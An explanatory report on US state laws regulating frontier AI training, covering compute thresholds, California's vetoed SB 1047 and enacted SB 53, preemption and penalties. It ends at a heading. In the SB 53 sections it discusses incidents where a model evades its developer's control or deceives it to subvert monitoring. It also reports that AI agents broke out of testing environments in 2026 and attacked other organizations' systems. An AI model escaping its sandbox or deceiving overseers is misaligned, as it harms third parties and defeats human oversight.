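# State regulation of frontier AI model training in the United States: compute thresholds, remedies, and tension with federal policy

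## Terms and legal background

State laws on frontier AI training in the United States are new and aimed at the few companies that build the largest AI models. California's statute, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and statutes in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These statutes define a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They mainly require developers to publish how they assess and limit the risk of catastrophe, and to report serious incidents to the state. President Trump's administration opposes such laws and wants a single federal standard instead, which Congress has not yet enacted.

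Most of the debate is about whom the laws cover, what a state can do to a company that breaks them, and whether one state may set rules for a technology that companies build once and sell everywhere.

### Training and how to count it

A model's *parameters* are a very large set of numbers that encode nothing useful when training starts. The developer's computers run text and other data through the model, compare its prediction of what comes next with what actually came next, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this across trillions of words. After this long first phase, called *pre-training*, developers usually *fine-tune* the model on narrower material and reward it for good answers, a method called *reinforcement learning*.

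A *floating-point operation*, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. *Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI data centers, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 of these chips a year at full rated speed, which real training runs do not reach.

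The legal thresholds for models are based on the total number of operations used in training, however long it lasts. This total is easy to confuse with a speed, because chip makers rate their products in operations per second. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a detailed comparison of the state laws from a Washington think tank, makes this mistake when it expands FLOPs as operations "per second".

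### Why lawmakers chose compute

A model's abilities become clear only after training, and some only after release. A legislature that wants safeguards in place earlier needs a test that a developer can apply in advance. Training compute works as such a test because a developer can estimate it from the planned size of the model and amount of data, and must do so anyway to budget for the run. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data.

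Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, assuming optimistic chip rental prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments. A high threshold therefore leaves out most universities and start-ups, although the same number of operations gets cheaper every year.

Compute is only loosely linked to danger. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, but there are exceptions at every step. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a crude proxy and would use it only as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a regulator's attention. Tests of what those models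 can do would then determine which precautions to require.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) is more critical, calling 10^26 arbitrary and arguing that smaller models, trained on smaller datasets, can also set the frontier of capability. This objection seems strongest against a law that would judge a model's danger by compute alone. It is weaker against a law that uses compute to decide which companies must explain their practices, though such a law will still miss a small but dangerous model.

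### Where 10^26 came from

The figure entered American policy through an order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Relying on the Defense Production Act, the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing powerful general-purpose models. The companies had to report:

- their training activities, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats;
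- who owned and held the *model weights* (the trained parameters), and how they secured them;
- the results of *red-teaming*, that is, structured attempts to find a model's flaws and dangerous abilities.

The Secretary was to decide which models these duties should cover. Until then, they applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The 10^26 threshold therefore began as a temporary trigger for reporting, and companies did not need the government's permission to train models above it.

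President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The order's compute threshold remains in state law, where CSIS traces the high thresholds to that order. A later federal order, number 14409 of 2026, revives some of the same tasks, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the new order's oversight of advanced models as voluntary, with no licensing.

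The European Union set its threshold at a tenth of the American figure. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it must amend the figure when technical progress makes that necessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the EU pairs its lower threshold with more extensive duties than Biden's order did, including model evaluation. The tenfold difference affects how many models a law covers: *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26.

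A threshold also depends on which operations count. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes compute used for pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total. That figure dates from 2024, and developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so excluding the later phases would now matter more.

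### Rules on making a model and rules on using one

A rule on *use* governs someone who uses an AI system for a particular task, such as an employer who screens job applicants with it. States have many such rules. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026), which surveys AI legislation, lists employment, housing, finance and health care among the areas where businesses face growing duties. A rule on *development* governs the company that makes the model, regardless of what its customers do with it, and can apply before the company has any customers.

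Compute thresholds are suitable only for rules on AI development. A hiring program may need very little compute and still treat applicants unfairly, so Heim and Koessler would base rules on AI in hiring or education on the type of application.

The two kinds of rule also differ in geographic reach. A company can change how it screens applicants in one state without changing its practice elsewhere. But developers do not normally train a separate model for each state, so a state rule on how to train or test a model is likely to affect the product that everyone in the country uses. A duty to publish a document is easier to confine to one state because the developer can meet it without altering the model.

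### What a state may regulate

American states can legislate without a specific grant of authority because they hold what courts call the *police power*, a general power to govern that includes protecting public health, safety and welfare. *Federal Preemption*, a legal primer for Congress (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), notes that the federal government has no such power. Congress must base each law on a clause of the Constitution, often the one that lets it regulate commerce among the states.

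A state's courts can also hear a case against a company based elsewhere if the company deliberately does business in the state and the dispute arises from that business. The Supreme Court set out the modern principle in 1945, when it let Washington State collect unemployment contributions from a Missouri shoe company that employed salesmen in Washington. A developer that sells subscriptions to New Yorkers is in a similar position. Most of the largest American developers have their headquarters in California, so this rule matters more to New York and Illinois than to California. The rule determines only whether the company must answer in the state's courts, and the company can still argue there that the state's law is invalid.

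### When federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and *preemption* is the displacement of state law that results. The decisive issue is what Congress intended. Adkins and colleagues set out the kinds that the Supreme Court recognizes:

- *Express preemption*: Congress states in the statute that it displaces state law. The Airline Deregulation Act, for example, bars states from making laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services.
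- *Field preemption*: federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains even for state rules in harmony with it. Nuclear safety is such a field.
- *Conflict preemption*: a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs a federal purpose. If federal law banned avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state banned those with less than 8 percent, no seller could comply with both.

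Federal law can set a *floor*, a minimum that states may exceed, or a *ceiling*, which also bars stricter state rules. Federal hazardous-waste law sets a floor because it expressly lets states impose stricter requirements. Such a provision, which lists the laws a statute leaves untouched, is called a *savings clause*.

Federal law can set a ceiling on state regulation even when the statute does not expressly say so. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that a person could not sue Honda under state law for building a car without a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had wanted carmakers to be free to choose among several kinds of passive restraint, and such claims would have taken that choice away. The claim failed even though the federal statute contained a savings clause for ordinary lawsuits, so a savings clause is useful to a state but does not guarantee that a state rule survives.

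The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' historic police powers unless that purpose is clear. Adkins and colleagues find that the Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, so a state that invokes it to defend an AI safety law could not be sure a court would apply it.

Preemption requires a federal law that displaces state law. Without a federal frontier AI statute, opponents of the state laws have turned to the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts read into that clause an unwritten limit on the states, called the *dormant Commerce Clause*. States may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject (National Council for the Social Studies, 2024). Courts apply separate tests to the two prohibitions, and Open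 Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, describes the test for incidental burdens as much more deferential to the state.

The standard recent example is California's ban on selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined breeding pigs, wherever the farm is. Producers complained of hardship across the country. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023, finding, according to EBSCO's *Commerce Clause*, that California had not purposefully discriminated against out-of-state economic interests. The R Street Institute's advocacy paper *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* disputes the comparison, arguing that building and deploying AI affects interstate commerce much more than older technologies did. Both pork and AI cross state lines, so the harder question is whether a particular legal duty burdens interstate commerce too heavily for the benefit it brings.

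### What a state can do to a violator

A legislature that creates a duty also chooses the *remedies*, which are what a court can order when someone breaches that duty. A *civil penalty* is money that the violator pays to the state, without a criminal conviction. An *injunction* is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. An injunction can matter more than a financial penalty to a very rich company, because a judge can punish disobedience as contempt of court. *Damages* are money for the person who suffered the harm, and courts sometimes add *punitive damages* to punish and deter. Adkins and colleagues describe an award of punitive damages against a nuclear laboratory after plutonium contaminated an employee.

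The legislature also decides who may sue to enforce the law. A *private right of action* lets individuals sue over a violation, as a federal civil rights statute, Section 1983, lets people sue state officials who violate their rights. The legislature can instead choose *exclusive attorney general enforcement*, which lets only the state's chief lawyer sue under the statute. This protects companies from large numbers of private suits, but it makes enforcement depend on one office's budget, technical skill and willingness to sue. An injured person may still be able to sue under ordinary negligence law, unless the statute rules that out.

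### The cases

- California's SB 1047: veto in September 2024
- California's SB 53: signature in September 2025, in force since January 2026
- New York's RAISE Act: signature in December 2025, in force from 1 January 2027
- Illinois's SB 315: passage in 2026, in force from 1 January 2027
- California's lawsuit against OpenAI: 2026
- The White House campaign against state AI laws, and Utah's HB 286: 2025–2026
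- Court challenges to state AI laws: 2025–2026
- Bills in Congress to override state frontier AI laws: 2025–2026

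## California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024

SB 1047 would have used the threshold of 10^26 operations to impose safety duties, whereas President Biden's order had used it only to trigger reporting. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024, and the legislature passed it by the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### Which models the bill covered

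The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a *covered model* as one whose training used more than 10^26 operations and whose training compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer had to make a reasonable estimate of that cost.

The cost test could easily have been the harder of the two to meet. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, assuming cheap chips. At that rate, training would cost more than $100 million only above about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, or about 2.9 × 10^26 if computing prices halved. The bill adjusted the dollar figure for inflation but not for cheaper computing, so falling prices would have let developers train larger and larger models without coming under the law.

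Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and took on a developer's full duties for it. Lesser changes generally produced a *covered model derivative*, and the original developer's duties extended to those too. The definition of a derivative was poorly drafted. Read literally, it excluded copies whose fine-tuning cost $10 million or less. Other clauses partly filled this gap by requiring the developer's tests to consider modifications of every kind.

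Starting in January 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset both compute figures every year, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have had to consider, among other factors, how much computing power had gone into models that seemed likely to cause serious harm. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, so even if it had lowered the main compute figure to 10^25, the bill would still not have covered a model that cost $20 million to train.

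SB 1047's definition of a developer applied wherever a company had its headquarters, so a firm in Seattle or London that trained a covered model would have had the same duties as one in San Francisco, to the extent that California's courts had jurisdiction over it.

### What developers had to do

Most of the duties concerned *critical harm*, which meant harm of the following kinds that a covered model or a derivative caused or materially enabled:

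- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, where the conduct would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

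Some duties applied before training started. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. It had to be able to carry out a *full shutdown*, which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. It also had to write a *safety and security protocol* explaining how it would test for critical harm, how the tests allowed for later changes to the model, and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer followed it. The developer had to publish a copy, removing only trade secrets, confidential information and details that would endanger the public, and the attorney general could ask for the full version. The developer also had a general duty to take reasonable care that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

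Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The bill barred release if an unreasonable risk remained. It applied the same rules to a company's own use of a model for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, since a model can do damage before any customer has access to it. The developer would have made the judgment without needing the state's approval in advance, but the attorney general could have challenged it in court.

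The bill would have continued oversight once a model was in use. From 2026, it would have required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the audit report with the same limited redactions. Illinois later took up its own version of the audit requirement. The bill also required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign an annual statement of compliance, and it gave the developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. It barred the developer from retaliating against employees who warned the state of an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply.

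SB 1047 would also have put duties on companies that rent out computing power. It defined a *computing cluster* as a linked set of machines that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations a second. About 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips could reach that speed, and at that rate they would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster's operator would have had to record who the customer was and how it paid, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to be able to shut down the machines the customer was using.

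### What the state could do to a violator

Under the bill, only the attorney general could have sued for breaches of the safety duties, although an employee who suffered retaliation could have sought a court order. The civil penalties would have depended on who committed the violation and on its consequences.

| Violation | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|
| One that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety, from 2026 | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute; 30% for any later violation |
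| A developer's breach of its safety duties without such harm or risk | None specified |
| A computing cluster operator's breach of its duties | $50,000; $100,000 for any later violation; $10 million in total for related violations |
| Silencing or punishing a whistleblower | The existing penalty in California's Labor Code |

Suppose a developer spent just over $100 million on training compute, enough to bring the model within the bill's scope, and released it without running the tests in its protocol. If the lapse led to an attack that injured people, the attorney general could seek up to about $10 million. A later violation of this kind involving the same model could add up to about $30 million. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, the two limits would be $100 million and $300 million.

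If the developer skipped the same tests but caused no harm and no imminent danger, the percentage penalties did not apply. The attorney general could still seek an injunction, which might require the developer to run the tests or withdraw the model. The bill also let the attorney general seek damages, punitive damages and legal fees, without a cap on any of them. These remedies were probably a greater threat to a large developer than the percentage penalties, which were small compared with the $500 million of damage that could count as a critical harm.

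The bill would have required courts deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care to consider the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of companies making similarly powerful models. The comparison could have pushed developers with weak protocols toward the industry's norm, though it would have achieved little if the whole industry was careless. The bill would also have barred developers from using contracts to shift their liability to customers.

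### The case for the bill

In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener argued that companies were building a dangerous technology under promises that nobody could enforce, and that Congress was too paralysed to act. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of modern AI, also supported it. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter asking Governor Newsom to approve it.

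The most detailed defence came from Anthropic, an AI developer that the bill would probably have covered. In a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) judged that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Several leading developers already had safety policies similar to the protocols in the bill, but nothing stopped a company from making misleading claims about its policy or its test results. SB 1047 would have required every large developer to have a policy and be honest about it.

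Anthropic also saw an advantage in linking liability to the protocol. A careless protocol would weaken a company's position in court after a disaster, so the company would have a reason to write a good one without the state dictating its contents. That seems a sensible way to regulate when nobody yet knows which precautions work best. However, Anthropic was not neutral, because it already had such a policy and the bill would have cost it less than it would have cost a competitor without one.

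Amendments in August removed a proposed state Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, but Anthropic still had reservations. The attorney general could seek injunctions in advance, which Anthropic called a "vector for overreach". It also worried that state rules for auditors might divert audits from the main safety questions.

### The case against the bill

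Supporters had the most difficulty answering the objection about *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and change. In a letter published by the House Science Committee (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that developers would stop releasing these models if the law held them liable for what other people did with the models, and that small companies that could not afford to train an advanced model would then lose access to free ones. She added that no entrepreneur would build on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

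The final bill largely dealt with her point about switching models off, because the shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled. Customers who used a model through the developer's own servers could still have lost access in a shutdown. Her point about liability still applied, because an open-weight developer would have had to take reasonable care over modified copies that it could neither monitor nor recall. Before release, it would therefore have had to consider what the model could do once someone had removed its safeguards. This would have meant little more than some testing for a model with no dangerous abilities, but it might have prevented the release of a dangerous one, which supporters could fairly regard as the purpose of the law.

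After the August amendments, Lofgren wrote again, this time with Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in Congress. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued that the bill would do little to stop weapons, because someone in another state could publish a modified model and Californians could download it. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make such weapons. Their argument works well against rules on modified copies, which anyone can make, but less well against rules on the original developers, which were few and had strong reasons to do business in California.

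SB 1047 would have placed little direct burden on start-ups, because a company had a developer's duties only if it spent more than $100 million on training, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model. Opponents nevertheless often described the bill as a burden on start-ups. The California Chamber of Commerce told poll respondents that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and only 28 percent supported the bill. Polls with friendlier wording found large majorities in favor, so none of these polls is strong evidence of what the public wanted.

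Lofgren and Eshoo argued more carefully that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies might gain influence over the regulator and use it to protect themselves from competition. The bill partly guarded against this by reserving only one of the board's nine seats for the AI industry and excluding anyone with a financial interest in a company under the board's authority.

Critics also doubted that the science could support such legal duties. Lofgren pointed out that there were no standard tests for critical harm, and she saw little evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties but ample evidence of misinformation and discrimination. Anthropic agreed that the science was immature but expected serious misuse to become possible within as little as one to three years. It therefore wanted a flexible law, while Lofgren wanted further study first. Waiting is risky when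 the possible harm is mass casualties. Without agreed tests, though, a company would have had to guess how a court would interpret "reasonable care", and that uncertainty was a real drawback of the bill.

Other companies objected to California acting at all. OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks were a matter for federal agencies with the right expertise, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers would leave California. ThePrint reported that Meta also warned the bill would make the state unfavorable to AI development. Leaving California would not by itself have exempted a developer, because the bill's duties did not depend on where the developer was based, though a company could have chosen not to release its models in the state.

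Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly true, because OpenAI objected to the state overseeing safety protocols more than to the protocols themselves. OpenAI preferred federal rules, but the federal measures it praised relied heavily on voluntary commitments and on Biden's order, which President Trump revoked five months later.

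### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). The Assembly approved an amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the amendments 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The legislature did not override the veto, which would have required the votes of two-thirds of the members of each house, or 54 in the Assembly.

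In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this focus could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous.

Governor Newsom was right that size is a poor measure of danger. Biden's order had set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, but SB 1047 had no equivalent. A specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations might have posed the weapons risk that worried the bill's supporters, but the bill would not have required its developer to test it.

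This was a good reason to extend the bill to some smaller models but a weaker reason to veto it, because the veto left developers of large models without these duties too. Newsom's argument holds only if people would have become less careful about small models once a law covered large ones, and he offered no evidence that they would. Size determined which companies had to assess their models, but the bill did not treat every large model as dangerous, since a company could release its model if the assessment found no unreasonable risk.

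Newsom also wanted a framework that could keep pace with the technology. He did not mention that the state agency would have revised the compute thresholds every year. Those revisions would not have met his concern about small models, because the $100 million cost minimum would have excluded them at any compute threshold. A better objection would have been that the legislature fixed the wrong number in the statute by setting that minimum there.

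Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings or handled sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. But setting matters less for the harms in SB 1047 than for harms such as unfair hiring, since a person seeking help with a weapon could use an ordinary chatbot. The bill also set no standards for basic functions such as summarising a document, except where they contributed to a critical harm. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, described most of what the bill demanded as having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That understates the bill, which also barred risky releases, but it is closer to the text than Newsom's account.

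Finally, Newsom wrote that any California law must rest on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities are developing. Wiener called the suggestion that his bill lacked such evidence "patently absurd" and complained that the governor's office had not raised its concerns in time to amend the bill. The evidence on catastrophic harm was thin in 2024, as Lofgren had argued. But Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might "well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a frontier AI law that relies mainly on disclosure.

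## California's SB 53, in force since January 2026

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to recommend a different approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. In its June 2025 report, the group called for more disclosure by developers, reporting of serious incidents, whistleblower protections and outside evaluation.

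Senator Wiener based much of his next bill, SB 53, on those recommendations. According to LegiScan's legislative record, *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate first passed the bill 37 to 0 in May, before the group had reported. The Assembly passed an amended version 59 to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the changes 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

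SB 53 consists mainly of disclosure duties and a requirement that the largest developers follow the safety rules they publish. It omits SB 1047's ban on risky releases, shutdown requirement and general duty of reasonable care.

### Two tiers of developer

The enacted text, which the AI law archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The law therefore covers a company as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that figure. The definition has no geographic limit.

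A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory controlled by a technology giant would therefore qualify, but a start-up with few sales would not, even if it had raised billions of dollars from investors.

| | Frontier developer below $500 million | Large frontier developer |
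|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report at release | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
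| Risk a civil penalty under the act | No | Yes |

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the revenue test, arguing that small companies can also build dangerous models and citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The governor's working group had also advised against generic tests based on a company's size. The objection is sound with regard to danger, since a developer's low revenue does not make its model safer. The legislature included the test to avoid burdening smaller companies, although few companies that can afford 10^26 operations are small.

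### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of the duties concern *catastrophic risk*. The term means a material risk, which the developer could foresee, that building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

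- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

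Because of the condition about human oversight, an attack on a power grid would apparently fall outside the second item if a criminal closely directed the model, however much damage the attack did. An earlier version of the bill covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". It also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", whereas the enacted law requires a single incident. A model that helped to steal $2 billion through thousands of separate frauds might therefore not meet the definition.

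### The frontier AI framework

A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must explain the company's approach to ten matters:

- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
- setting thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing against them;
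- applying safeguards on the basis of those tests;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures;
- protecting the weights of unreleased models;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
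- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
- managing risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The law specifies which topics a company must address but sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a company has to explain its approach to outside testing but does not have to commission any.

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can therefore weaken the framework without the state's permission, and the public may learn of the change only after it has taken effect. But the company must give a reason, which may be embarrassing if it made the change because a competitor was about to release a better model.

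### Reports at release and on internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a *transparency report* no later than the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most of this would appear in ordinary product documentation anyway.

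Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and other steps taken under their frameworks. They may put all of this in a *system card*, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

SB 53 does not itself stop a company from releasing a model whose assessment shows a serious catastrophic risk. The company would have to publish a summary of that result. Releasing the model would break the law only if the company's own framework ruled it out.

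A transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to someone else, but a model can do damage before then. Large frontier developers must therefore also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster-response agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center now links to a portal where developers can submit the summaries confidentially.

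The public cannot read the summaries, because the law exempts them from California's public records statute. Business groups still called quarterly reporting unnecessary and worried that criminals or foreign governments would steal the information from the state. The law requires the office to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. A more basic weakness is that the statute sets no number or quality standard for the assessments a company must summarise, so the value of the summaries depends largely on the company's framework.

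### False statements and redactions

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. A company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim could still break the law.

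This ban addresses a concern Anthropic raised about misleading safety claims during the debate over SB 1047. Under SB 53, a large developer that falsely claims to have tested whether a model could help with biological weapons faces a penalty, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request an unredacted safety protocol, but SB 53 has no such provision, so the attorney general would have to use other legal means to obtain one.

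### Critical safety incidents

All frontier developers must report *critical safety incidents* to the Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or removes them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
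4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, developers do not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody has yet been hurt, even though the thief could use the model for years. They also do not have to report a loss of control that only destroys property, unless it meets the $1 billion test for catastrophic risk or involves the kind of deception covered by the law's fourth category of reportable incident.

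Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as covering only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophe. It omits deception by a model, the only kind of incident that a developer must report even if no harm follows. The law still has the gap that worried advocates. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and attacked other organizations' systems. If such an attack injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, the developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer and shown a materially increased catastrophic risk.

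The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly, and state whether it involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The legislature's analysts read this as an additional duty that does not replace the 15-day report.

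The statute does not define "discover", as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out. The 15-day reporting period could start when an engineer first notices odd behavior or when the company concludes, possibly weeks later, that it was an incident. Business groups complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, but the law largely addresses this by letting companies amend their reports later.

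Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office must review only the developers' reports. Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary that does not identify the companies. It can also share individual reports with other state agencies or the federal government.

### The civil penalty

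A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it:

- fails to publish or send a compliant document that the act requires;
- makes a prohibited false statement;
- fails to report an incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the act gives individuals no right to sue over these breaches. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek an injunction or damages for them, but SB 53 does not expressly grant either power. California could therefore use SB 53 to fine a company for breaking its framework, but it would need another legal basis to have a court halt the release.

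The $1 million limit is less than 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. SB 1047's penalties, by contrast, would have grown with the cost of training the model. A company's total penalty under SB 53 also depends on what counts as one violation, which the act does not define. If a developer ignored a safeguard in its framework for 100 days, a court could impose up to $1 million if it treated this as one violation, or up to $100 million if it counted each day separately.

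The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue must also publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid false statements, but it faces no civil penalty under the act for breaking these rules, even if it conceals a fatal loss of control. In his summary of the law announcing its signing, the Governor of California (2025) mentioned a civil penalty for noncompliance but not this limit.

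Smaller developers still face some legal risk. Their safety staff can sue them for retaliation, and the act preserves remedies under other laws. For instance, the attorney general might argue that a breach of SB 53 is also an unlawful business practice under California's general unfair competition statute, but SB 53 does not settle whether that argument would work. Smaller developers' duties are otherwise close to voluntary, which makes the trade groups' complaint about the revenue test stronger than the act's list of duties suggests.

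### Writing rules that the state can enforce

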